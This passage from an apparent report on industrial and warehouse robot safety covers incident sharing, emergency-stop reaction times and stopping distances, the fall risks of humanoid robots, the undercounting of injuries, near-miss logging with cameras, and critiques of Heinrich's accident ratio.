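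The closest workplace comparison is mining, where driverless haul trucks share roads with vehicles that have drivers. Australian mining regulators publish accounts of serious events so that other mines can learn from them. In 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart at an intersection, and the two collided. The cart's driver did not know which route the control system had assigned to the truck. The state regulator pointed to weaknesses in how the mine managed changes to its roads in the control system. Another mine could use that finding within the week to check how its own drivers learn about new routes.

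An account that explains how an incident happened and which safeguard failed is much more useful than a line in a table of injuries. The system works in mining partly because the industry has specialised inspectors and relatively few operators. Warehouses have no such inspectors and many more operators, and a general workplace inspectorate would struggle to investigate every robot near miss in the same depth. Mining trucks mostly follow mapped routes, so their failures may differ from those of robots that rely more on learned control.

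### Objections to sharing

Company lawyers have good reason to be wary of sharing incident reports, because a frank report that names a root cause could help an injured worker sue the employer, or help the employer sue the robot's maker. Responsibility is also less settled for AI-driven robots than for older machines, as Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI*, their review of American, British and EU policy. If an integrator retrains a maker's model on an employer's data and the robot then hits someone, all three may prefer to write down as little as possible.

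Supporters of sharing reply that the law can protect reports made for learning, as it does in aviation. Deciding how far to extend that protection is difficult. An employer that ignored ten complaints about a blind corner should not be able to hide them by sending them to a confidential database. A sensible rule would protect the report itself but keep the underlying evidence, such as recordings, maintenance records and witnesses, available to courts and inspectors.

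Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because other users rarely need the confidential parts of a report. They need to know the robot's model and software version, its task, what it did and which safeguard failed. A report can include all of this without camera recordings of the packing hall or the weights of the neural network. A regulator or the manufacturer may need more, but can receive it privately.

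Incident reports are harder to anonymize for robots than for aircraft. Thousands of flights a day look much alike, but only a handful of warehouses may use a particular humanoid. If a shared log mentions a humanoid dropping a bin at a site in Georgia, competitors may guess which company was involved. The log can omit the site and give only an approximate date, but it isn't worth sharing without the robot's model. The manufacturer will therefore usually have to accept being named. That seems fair, since it sells the same robot to other companies whose workers might be hurt.

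The burden of reporting depends on which events count as reportable. The invented warehouse in the previous section had hundreds of protective stops, and a separate report on each would be of no use to anyone outside it. Sites could share reports of injuries and of near misses that could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone, and only count the rest. A site that logs its events properly already has most of the information a report needs. Duplication is a more reasonable complaint, because an attack on a robot that injures a worker could require one report about the injury and another about the security breach, with different deadlines. Regulators could at least accept the same description of the event in both reports.

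Comparing makers by their number of incidents can also mislead, because their robots may run for very different lengths of time. If maker A has 30 reported incidents in 15 million robot-hours and maker B has three in 500,000, A has ten times as many incidents but only two per million robot-hours, compared with B's six. Publishing robot-hours with the incidents would prevent this mistake, and most makers of connected robots could supply them easily. The rates could still mislead, since B's robots may do more dangerous work or A's customers may report more honestly. With only three incidents, B's rate is also very uncertain.

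Common categories would help, too. Allmendinger and colleagues note that existing databases do not agree on what an incident is, and the "collaborative" label in the Ohio study was similarly loose. One aim of the Commission's draft guidance is to align reports with the OECD's common reporting framework, but a framework for AI in general is probably too coarse for robots. Two reports of a "system failure" may describe a cart that failed to detect a crouching person and an arm that dropped a box, and the two need different repairs.

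Employers can get part of the benefit without waiting for the EU's 2028 deadline or a new American law. A company that buys 20 carts can ask for a contract clause requiring the maker to report serious incidents and dangerous near misses with the same model at other sites, within a fixed number of days and without naming the customer involved. In return, the company would report its own to the maker. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, but large customers have it, and a maker that has to warn one of them has little reason not to warn its other customers.

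## Can a person stop the robot in time?

The four views on what to rely on depend partly on testable facts, including how much an emergency stop can do. The time available to prevent contact is the robot's distance from the person divided by its speed. A cart 2 metres away, moving at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, would reach the person in 1.3 seconds.

Most of the experiments date from the 1980s and early 1990s. They used industrial robot arms and small groups of volunteers, and several of the groups were all male. None of the robots used AI.

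### How quickly people press the button

Sugimoto and colleagues (1984) gave people a teach pendant, the handheld control technicians use to program a robot arm. When a participant pressed the button to raise the arm, it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) reports that participants took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop. Two standard deviations above the mean, a common allowance for slower responses, was 1.42 seconds. That makes the standard deviation about 0.45 seconds, nearly as long as the mean, so some people must have been very slow, and even 1.42 seconds is not a worst case.

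The Japanese researchers used the slower figure, 1.42 seconds, to choose a safe speed for programming. An arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels 19.8 centimetres in that time, and they expected a worker's face to be 20 to 30 centimetres away. American and international standards allowed 25 centimetres per second, a limit that Helander and colleagues called "clearly arbitrary". ISO 10218 still uses it as the maximum for reduced speed.

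Helander and colleagues then ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. An arm moved back and forth to a target 20 to 30 times and went too far on three of those movements. The men had to hit a large button when they saw this happen. At 15 centimetres per second, they took about 0.40 seconds, and the arm overran by 6 centimetres. At 45 centimetres per second, they took only about 0.25 seconds because the faster overrun was easier to see, and the arm overran by 10.9 centimetres, less than twice as far.

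That is close to the best a person can do, because the men had practised, knew exactly where the arm should stop, and had nothing else to watch.

People react more slowly to a robot starting when they are busy with a task, as Fukaya found in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (1993). In preliminary tests, participants rested a hand on a small industrial arm and pressed a key when they felt it start. They took 0.39 seconds on average when their other hand was at the key and they had waited less than ten seconds. They took 0.92 seconds when they were reading, had waited two or three minutes and had to reach for the key. Participants who had to rely on sight were slower than those who could feel the arm move. Those who relied on hearing did worse still, missing 30% of the starts from half a metre away and half of them from a metre and a half, although the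 room was no noisier than an office.

Fukaya's main experiment compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24, all holding the button. The two groups were about equally fast when they only watched a larger arm. When they also did mental arithmetic while feeling for movement, the older group averaged 0.44 seconds and the younger group 0.29. Three of the older people were as quick as the young ones, so age alone did not reliably predict speed. Fukaya considered testing workers and choosing the fast ones, but pointed out that even fast people lose concentration when nothing happens for a long time, so it would be better to make the work safe for people who react slowly.

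The design of the button makes a smaller difference. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested two button sizes in ten positions with 12 men aged 21 to 30. The timer started when the participant's fingers left a touch pad, so it measured the reach but not the time taken to notice the fault. A one-inch button on the front of the pendant was fastest, at 0.110 seconds, and a half-inch button on the left side was slowest, at 0.169. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 9 centimetres in the extra time. Other tests from the 1980s found that people were slower to press buttons with guards, which are meant to prevent accidental presses, and missed them more often than unguarded ones.

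Reach matters more when the button is not already in the hand. Helander and colleagues estimated the time for the hand movement with Fitts' law, a standard formula in the study of human movement:

*movement time = k × log₂(distance ÷ button size + 0.5)*

The constant *k* is about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With *k* at 0.1, reaching a 2.5-centimetre button 30 centimetres from the hand takes about 0.36 seconds, and reaching one twice as wide takes about 0.27. The formula does not cover walking. If the nearest button is on a wall, a cart moving at walking pace travels another metre for every metre the person has to walk to the button.

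### Deciding that something is wrong

Even a person who can move quickly must first decide to press the emergency stop. Helander and colleagues modelled this decision with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a real signal from similar-looking noise. Here the signal is a dangerous movement and the noise is the robot's normal movement. A person who is more willing to press will miss fewer dangerous movements but stop the robot more often for safe ones. If supervisors complain about every needless stop, workers will wait for stronger evidence and miss more dangerous movements.

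Hoshi and Sugimoto (2015), in *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines*, write that stopping too early loses some production, while stopping too late cannot be undone. They therefore advise people who are unsure to stop early. This is also the practical reason not to blame anyone for pressing the emergency stop unnecessarily.

Missed movements are harder to study than slow reactions because a person who never presses the stop button has no reaction time to measure. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore counted failures to respond and measured overrun distance, in tests with nine men aged 20 to 30. Average reaction times that leave out misses, as Fukaya's did for hearing, make people look more reliable than they are.

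Learned control probably makes the decision harder. The men in the pilot knew that any movement past the target was wrong. A picking robot that plans a new path for every box has no fixed target, and an odd swing of the arm may be a sensible way round an obstacle. A worker who has seen many odd but harmless movements will need longer to recognise a dangerous one. None of these experiments tested this, but they would be easy to repeat with an AI-driven arm.

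### How far the robot travels

The distance a robot covers before braking starts is its speed multiplied by the reaction time. Braking then adds to this distance. If the robot slows at a steady rate, its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The table assumes a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a round number for illustration and not a figure for any particular robot.

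| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.53 s (mean, Sugimoto) | 0.13 m | 0.01 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.92 s (mean, reading and reaching, Fukaya) | 0.23 m | 0.01 m | 0.24 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.42 s (slower response, Sugimoto) | 0.36 m | 0.01 m | 0.37 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.53 s | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.92 s | 1.4 m | 0.4 m | 1.8 m |
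| 1.5 m/s | 1.42 s | 2.1 m | 0.4 m | 2.5 m |

At reduced speed, a person with a button in hand has a reasonable chance of stopping an arm that is half a metre away in time. At walking pace, the robot travels more than a metre before stopping, even if the person reacts in the average time, and it covers most of that distance before the person presses the button. Better brakes would therefore help less than a scanner that reacts in a fraction of a second. The actual stopping distances are slightly longer because the signal takes time to get from the button to the brakes, particularly over a wireless link.

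An employer should replace the assumed braking distance with the manufacturer's data. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* has graphs for each robot model at full, two-thirds and one-third speed, with different loads. The distance for rotating joints is in degrees, so the employer has to convert it to centimetres. If an arm turns 20 degrees before it stops, a tool 80 centimetres from the joint moves about 28 centimetres. A longer tool on the same robot at the same settings would move further.

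Moving out of the way is sometimes better than pressing the emergency stop. On an open warehouse floor, stepping out of a cart's path may be quicker than reaching for the button. Fukaya argued that moving away works badly inside a robot cell, where there is little room to escape and a worker who jumps back may land in front of another machine. Stopping the robot is more dependable there, if the button is within the worker's reach.

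### Accidents that a button might have prevented

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was fixed. The worker watched the three robots complete two cycles. During the third, the worker entered one robot's area, and the robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig pierced the skull. These details come from an OSHA record summarised in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*.

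The robot was apparently making its normal movement, so there was no malfunction to notice, and the first sign of danger was the worker stepping in. An operator who saw this and had a finger near the button might have had time to press it. But if the arm was half a metre above the worker's head and moving at 1 metre per second, it would have arrived in half a second. The record does not include the arm's speed or the operator's position, so it is unclear whether a stop was possible. A safeguard that stopped the robot when someone entered its area, or a place to watch from outside the cell, would have been much more reliable than depending on someone to press the button.

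Other accidents in this report allow a rough comparison.

| Accident | Could a press have averted contact? |
|---|---|
| Worker wiped a dirty reflector and the robot resumed | Only before the cleaning started |
| Worker reached under a forklift's raised forks, Washington, 2015 | Yes, before reaching in, as the manual instructed |
| Worker entered a running robot cell, March 2018 | Possibly, if the operator was watching and very quick |
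| Second automated vehicle hit a worker who was working on the first, June 2021 | Only if the button stopped the second vehicle |
| Worker walked into an arm's working area and it pinned them against a pole | Possibly, if a colleague saw the worker enter |

Five accidents are too few to support a percentage, and investigators write about accidents, not about the times when someone pressed the emergency stop and avoided one. Still, in these accidents the surest chance to press it often came before the robot moved. Pressing it then keeps the robot from starting, but lockout does this better for anyone who has to work within reach.

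Japanese figures also suggest that lockout matters more than quick reactions. Of 23 deaths involving industrial robots in Japan between 2000 and 2009, 18 happened while workers were troubleshooting live machines, three during maintenance and two in normal operation, according to Hoshi and Sugimoto. They say lockout has not become widespread in Japan, probably because one worker who is slow to leave keeps the whole line from starting, though this delay is also how lockout protects workers.

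Pressing the emergency stop too late to prevent contact can still limit the harm. In the Washington case, the forklift began to move again with the worker slumped over it, and the colleague used the emergency stop to halt it. A late stop can also keep a cart from dragging someone or an arm from starting its next cycle. If the first blow caused the fatal injury in the 2018 case, a late stop could have done little for that worker.

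Freeing a trapped person is a separate task from stopping the robot and may mean releasing its brakes. A site therefore needs to test how it would free someone, as well as whether its buttons stop the robots.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Stopping a fixed robot arm usually leaves it in a safer state, but a two-legged humanoid may fall over when stopped. Its centre of gravity is high and its feet are small, as Subburaman (2023) explains, and its motors have to keep correcting its posture. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, because a robot frozen mid-step can topple. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, advises assuming that any locked pose is unstable.

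The average humanoid in the study group's data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If it fell like a uniform rigid pole, its head would be moving at almost 7 metres per second when it hit the floor. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still badly injure someone or trap them underneath.

Manuals for current legged robots treat a collapse as a normal result of an emergency stop. The *Emergency Halt Procedure* for Kangaroo, a two-legged robot, warns that the legs go limp and the robot collapses. It tells people to keep clear, and to attach the robot to a crane or other support before using the emergency stop. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* has the user hold the X2 robot by a rear handle or lean its back against a chair before switching off the joint forces. It recommends a damping mode first for a planned shutdown, but in an emergency the user goes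 straight to zero torque. According to Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, the legs of its RBQ robot do not lock after an emergency stop, so the robot can keep moving on stairs or a slippery floor.

Under ISO 13850, a person should be able to press an emergency stop without hesitating. Someone who has to consider where the robot will land cannot do that, and nobody can attach a crane in half a second. These instructions may be workable in a laboratory with trained staff, but they would be a poor basis for safety in a warehouse where temporary workers walk past.

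Prather and Keller propose classifying robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The last column of the table adds the main weakness of each response.

| Level | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | The robot collapses |
| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb its energy | It can still topple |
| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller and cover dangerous parts | It does this whoever is nearby |
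| 3 | Looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position | It needs working sensors and software |
| 3-1 | Does the same, with enough reserve power if the main supply fails | It still needs the sensors and software |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure would not endanger anyone | It may have to work slowly or keep its distance |

The higher levels need software to keep the robot balanced during a careful descent, but somebody may be pressing the button because the robot's software has gone wrong. Cutting the power works whatever the software is doing, but then the robot falls. A sensible compromise is a short controlled descent supervised by a separate safety controller, with a time limit after which the power goes off anyway. This is a Category 1 stop, and employers should ask how long it takes, because a robot that is still folding its legs can pinch a hand.

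Agility Robotics reached a similar design after trying simpler ones. The third generation of its humanoid Digit had only one safety-rated protection, a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. Stopping when the signal is lost is a safe default for ordinary machinery, but it created a new danger with Digit, which fell if communication failed. The later Digit has an onboard safety PLC and a Category 1 stop, and comes to a controlled stop if communication is lost.

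The Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, as Tangermann describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Kneeling lowers its centre of gravity and shortens any remaining fall. The robot kneels before anyone has to press a button, so the response depends on detecting people rather than on human reaction time.

A robot can also stop walking and hold its balance under power, which is a form of monitored standstill. This suits a protective stop but not an emergency stop, and the robot can still fall if someone bumps into it or the battery fails.

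Once a fall is unavoidable, it can only be controlled. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes "Safe Guided Falling", in which the drives damp the joints while a safety controller calculates the robot's position and the zones around it. Synapticon sells the controller, so impact measurements from crash dummies would be better evidence than its own description.

The simplest protection is to keep people at a distance from the robot. A humanoid 163 centimetres tall can reach at least that far from its feet if it falls without bending, and further if its arms are raised, it is carrying a box or it was walking when it lost power. A clear zone of 2 metres would be a cautious starting point for a robot of that size standing still, but the employer would need the manufacturer's fall tests to set the real figure. Such a zone takes up a lot of floor space and removes much of the reason for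 buying a robot meant to share space with people.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade show in 2025 that the humanoid industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Part of the difficulty is that most robot safety standards are written for robots with a base that is fixed or stands up without power. Prather and Keller found one exception, the American mobile-robot standard R15.08-1, but its stability requirements cover loads that are too heavy or too far from the base, not robots that must balance constantly.

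The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened consultation on it. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work started in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028. The draft still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval, and its requirements could change before then. Novanta, which takes part in the work, says the aim is to define the safety outcome and let manufacturers choose the technical method. That would allow kneeling, guided falling or a method nobody has tried yet.

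The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, although a remotely driven humanoid can fall just as hard. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2, on integrating it into a workplace, is still to come.

An employer that buys a humanoid before then should ask the manufacturer to show what happens when somebody presses the emergency stop while the robot is standing, while it is walking and while it is lifting a full load, and what happens when the battery is disconnected. The demonstration should show where the robot lands, how long the fall takes and how two people would lift the robot off someone trapped under it.

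## Are the logs complete, and do minor events predict serious injuries?

People often can't stop a robot in time, so a site needs to find its problems before an emergency. Near-miss logging is meant to do that, but it works only if the log captures most of what happens and the small events in it share causes with serious injuries.

### Two counts of the same deaths

Even for deaths, which should be the easiest events to count, researchers at the US institute NIOSH have published two very different totals. NIOSH (2017) reported 61 robot-related workplace deaths between 1992 and 2015, but Layne later found only 41 between 1992 and 2017. Layne used a national census of fatal injuries, which was also the source of the 61 according to ISHN's *Man v. machine* (2017), so a different data source does not explain the gap.

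The gap is probably wider than 20 for the years both counts cover. Nine of the deaths Layne counted happened between 2013 and 2017, and some may have come after 2015. Layne's total for 1992 to 2015 is therefore between 32 and 41, which is 20 to 29 below the earlier figure.

NIOSH gave no method for the 61 and has not publicly explained the difference. The most likely reason is that Layne left out cases where the description mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's usual job. If a welding-robot operator died after falling off a ladder in the car park, a simple keyword count would include the death and Layne would not. Searching OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" returns a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024, but also a doubtful match from April 2023 titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

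The figure of 41 is better documented, and CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, now cites Layne's study. But 41 is probably still too low, because Layne's keywords did not include "manipulator" or "effector", which are other words for a robot arm and its tool. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 descriptions, so the search mainly found cases where the writer had called the machine a robot.

People don't always agree on which injuries involve a robot. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes an operator who was moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition machine. The controller on the operator's waist bumped against the machine, which moved and pinned the operator to a wall. The industry calls these machines demolition robots, but a person steers them, so researchers could reasonably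 disagree about whether to count the injury.

### Missing codes and missing details

Standard injury codes would make these searches less dependent on wording. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced a new version of its codes with the 2023 data, including one for "Autonomous or robotic system failure". This only partly solves the problem, because the code belongs to a group for safety controls and equipment. In the 2018 death described earlier, the robot apparently made its normal movement and struck a worker who had walked into its area. Nothing in the robot had failed, so a coder might well not use the new code.

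OSHA has also applied the standard codes to employers' injury descriptions for the first time, again starting with the 2023 data, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). The codes should help researchers find similar cases, but they can't supply details that the employer never wrote down.

The Ohio compensation claims, mostly from manufacturing, show how many details are usually missing. Suresh and colleagues had two reviewers read each of the 1,076 descriptions and record four basic facts about the robot.

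| Question about the robot | Claims with an answer | Claims without one |
|---|---|---|
| Was it fixed or mobile? | 1,001 | 75 (7%) |
| Did it work collaboratively or automatically? | 849 | 227 (21%) |
| Was its power on? | 724 | 352 (33%) |
| Was it in a cage? | 486 | 590 (55%) |

The gaps are large enough to change the conclusions. Among the 486 claims with an answer about the cage, 336 (69%) involved an uncaged robot. But the uncaged share of all claims could be anywhere from 31%, if every unclear case involved a caged robot, to 86%, if none did, so the claims don't show whether most injuries happen without a cage. The answers on power are more useful despite the gaps, because at least 202 claims involved a robot with its power off, and an emergency stop could not have prevented those injuries.

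A short description can be enough. The reviewers answered all four questions from the description of one claim, in which a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand.

The claims also leave out whole groups of workers, because the Ohio insurer does not cover the self-employed, many contingent workers or most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Only four of the 1,076 claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities. The data are probably least complete for the companies with the most warehouse robots.

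The reporting threshold also affects how many injuries are counted. Sanders and colleagues found 77 severe robot accidents in federal reports over eight years, or about ten a year. The Ohio insurer alone received 159 claims over 20 years, or about eight a year, for robot-related injuries that kept workers off the job for more than seven days. The periods differ, but the federal reports leave out many injuries that keep people at home for weeks, because a worker can be off that long without a hospital stay or an amputation.

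### Why workers do not report

Suresh and colleagues write that injured workers may not file a claim because of fear of retaliation, lost work time or a poor understanding of the compensation system. In *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999) found similar reasons when they surveyed people doing comparable production jobs at three American industrial sites. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although more than 85% had work-related symptoms. The workers feared reprisals, thought that pain was a normal part of the job, or had reported something before and seen no response. Managers' goal of no reported injuries created further barriers.

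The reporting gap is probably smaller for robot injuries than for aches that build slowly, because a foot crushed by a cart is harder to keep quiet about. It could be larger for near misses, which leave no wound to treat and often have no witness.

Employers also leave out injuries that they know about or could easily discover. In *Organizational injury rate underreporting* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large American construction site with medical insurance records. They also asked workers how seriously each company took safety. Companies that workers rated poorly had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in their logs, compared with 47% for companies rated well. A customer comparing logged injury rates could easily have chosen one of the worse companies. The study covered construction, not robots, but a robot buyer who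 compares sites by their logs could make the same mistake.

Bonuses for injury-free periods make underreporting worse. If a crew gets a bonus after 90 days without an injury, a worker who hurts a hand on day 88 will lose everyone the bonus by reporting it. Paying for each report is not much better, because people will report trivial things. If a site pays bonuses at all, it should probably pay them for fixing hazards.

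### The allegations against Figure AI

Some companies may not have a log at all. In the lawsuit that the OECD's monitor misclassified, Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, alleges among other things that the company had none. He filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

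The complaint alleges that in his first week Gruendel found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. He later began to worry that near misses were happening and going untracked. In one alleged case, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door.

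Gruendel also says that he pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees near the robots, and that the company cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the work. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds that he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and objected in writing when the company ended its safety certification efforts. He lost his job a few days later, on 2 September 2025.

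A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel states in his complaint that he had received a $10,000 raise that summer, with a note praising his work. The timing may help his case, because California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions. The employer can rebut that presumption with evidence.

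The alleged events took place at the developer's own premises, so they are weak evidence of how Figure's customers run their sites. Whatever the court decides, an employer can ask any humanoid maker for its near-miss log and emergency stop certificate before buying.

### Can automatic records fill the gaps?

Automatic recording removes some of the reasons incidents go unreported, such as workers' fear of losing a bonus or angering a supervisor, but it can't record what the machine fails to detect. Layne describes the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979. A robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. Modern robots have far better sensors, but those on the forklift in Washington probably didn't detect the worker under its raised forks.

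Cameras around the site can watch places that the robot's own sensors don't cover. Their weakness is false alarms, because near misses are rare compared with harmless encounters. Suppose people and carts pass close to each other 10,000 times a week, and ten of those passes are real near misses. (These figures are invented.) The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless passes:

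*real alerts = 0.9 × 10 = 9*

*false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100*

Only about one alert in twelve is real, so whoever checks them will soon start skipping some. A stricter setting might flag just 0.1% of harmless passes but catch only six of the ten near misses. That would leave 16 alerts a week, which a technician can realistically review. The stricter setting is probably the better choice for most sites, provided that workers can still report the near misses it doesn't catch.

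Having two sources also lets a site estimate how much it is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The same method, capture–recapture, works for near misses:

*estimated total = (worker reports × camera records) ÷ events in both*

If workers report 12 near misses in a month, the cameras record 30 confirmed ones and six appear in both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 30 ÷ 6 = 60. The two lists together contain 36 different events, so both missed roughly 24. Workers reported six of the 30 events that the cameras recorded, or 20%.

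The estimate assumes that an event's chance of appearing on one list is independent of its chance of appearing on the other. But a dramatic near miss in a well-lit aisle is likely to appear on both, while an incident in which a worker reaches under raised forks at the back of the warehouse may appear on neither. This makes the estimate too low, so it is better treated as a warning about how many events both lists may miss than as a count of them.

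### Safety records as worker surveillance

A camera system that measures how close a cart came to a packer can also measure how long the packer was away from the bench. Using the recordings even once to question someone's break could discourage workers from reporting near misses.

A site can collect much of this information without identifying anyone. To find a dangerous crossing, it needs the time, the place, the speed of the cart and its distance from the nearest person. It can store those details, blur faces by default, and let only safety staff open the full recording of a serious event. A written agreement with workers' representatives should rule out using the recordings to measure productivity.

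Deliberate tampering is harder to handle. If the site punishes a worker who was recorded taping over a scanner, others will see the safety cameras as a trap, but the site can't leave the tape in place either. The best first response is to remove the tape, stop the cart until somebody has tested the scanner, and ask why the worker covered it. The agreement can reserve discipline for a few acts named in advance, such as deliberately sending a robot at a colleague.

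Recordings can also lead a site to blame the wrong cause. Software that tracks people will log an event as "person entered path of cart", which makes the worker sound careless. Someone on the floor has to point out that a stack of pallets was blocking the view.

### Heinrich's 300-29-1 ratio

Even a complete log would help prevent serious injuries only if the minor events in it were related to them. The usual argument that they are comes from Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

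People have drawn two conclusions from the triangle. One is that the ratio is roughly the same everywhere, so a site can work out how close it is to a serious injury by counting small events. The other is that minor and serious accidents have the same causes, so reducing the minor ones will reduce the serious ones too. A site could reject the fixed ratio and still benefit from logging near misses, but only if minor and serious accidents share at least some causes.

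Heinrich also defined a "major injury" as any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation authority, which includes much milder injuries than most people assume. By that definition, all 1,076 Ohio claims were major, including the cuts and bruises that kept nobody off work. His ratio therefore does not estimate how many near misses come before a death.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and the best-known critic of the ratio, argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original data are not available. He also pointed out that small American compensation claims had fallen much faster than large ones. If both had the same causes in the same proportions, they should have fallen at the same rate.

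In Ohio, by contrast, robot claims with more than seven days off work fell by 61% between 2001 and 2020, and medical-only claims fell by 48%. This fits somewhat better with the idea that minor and serious injuries share causes. But it is weak evidence, because less willingness to file claims could have lowered both.

Tests elsewhere have produced conflicting results. *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found that the fatal accident rate in Finnish construction tended to be higher when the overall accident rate was lower. This may be because people reported fewer minor accidents in the more dangerous years, or because deaths and minor injuries on building sites mostly have different causes, such as falls from a roof and cuts from a hand tool.

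In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments to follow each one individually. When a mine had more low-severity incidents, a later death there was more likely. The effect was weaker for milder incidents, and whether the results formed a triangle depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity.

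This is better evidence than the Finnish totals for a site that wants to learn from its own log, because it compares events at the same workplace over time. It supports paying more attention to an injury that puts someone in hospital than to one that needs a plaster. It gives less support for using near misses to predict serious injuries, because near misses are milder still and mostly absent from the records mines must file. Mines are also full of heavy vehicles and machinery, so a minor injury and a fatal one there may have more in common than a bruise from a light cart and a death under a forklift.

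### What the Ohio costs add

A small share of claims accounted for most of the costs in the Ohio data. Claims with more than seven days off work made up 15% of all claims and 91% of the $8.3 million in costs. Six workers with permanent total disability, who could never return to any kind of work, accounted for 49% of the costs. The median claim cost $532.

The types of event also ranked differently by number and by cost.

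| Type of event | Claims | Share of all costs | Median cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 41% | $508 | $5,503 |
| Overexertion | 222 | 27% | $885 | $10,121 |
| Slips, trips and falls | 114 | 30% | $767 | $21,498 |
| Harmful substances or environments | 93 | 1% | $279 | $782 |

Falls cost about 34 times as much as harmful exposures, though a site that counted events would treat the two as problems of similar size. The median costs are much closer than the averages because a typical fall is also cheap. Most of the difference comes from a few disasters that would have been hard to predict from the routine cases.

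Those disasters are so few that chance strongly affects the averages. Five falls in construction cost almost $1.3 million, more than half the cost of all 114 falls. Without them, the average fall would have cost about $10,800, close to the average for overexertion. This table doesn't show that falls around robots are four times as dangerous as being hit by a robot.

Compensation cost is also an imperfect measure of harm. The one death in the data cost the insurer about $155,000, less than a quarter of the average for a permanent total disability, because a worker who survives may need care and income for decades. Ranking hazards by compensation cost alone would therefore put a death below a permanently disabling injury.

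### Potential severity and rising counts

If most of the harm comes from a few events, a site's managers should focus more on which near misses could have killed someone than on how many there were. Suppose carts bump workers' ankles 50 times a year, and a driverless forklift once lowers its forks with somebody underneath, who gets out in time. Padding the carts' bumpers could sharply cut the total number of injuries and near misses, making the site look much safer on a chart of monthly totals, but the forklift would be just as dangerous.

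Calculating a machine's kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed, can make the ranking less subjective. At 1.5 metres per second, a 60-kilogram cart carries about 68 joules and a 3-tonne forklift about 3,400, or 50 times as much. Slowly descending forks can still crush someone, so the person doing the ranking should also consider what could fall, clamp or trap.

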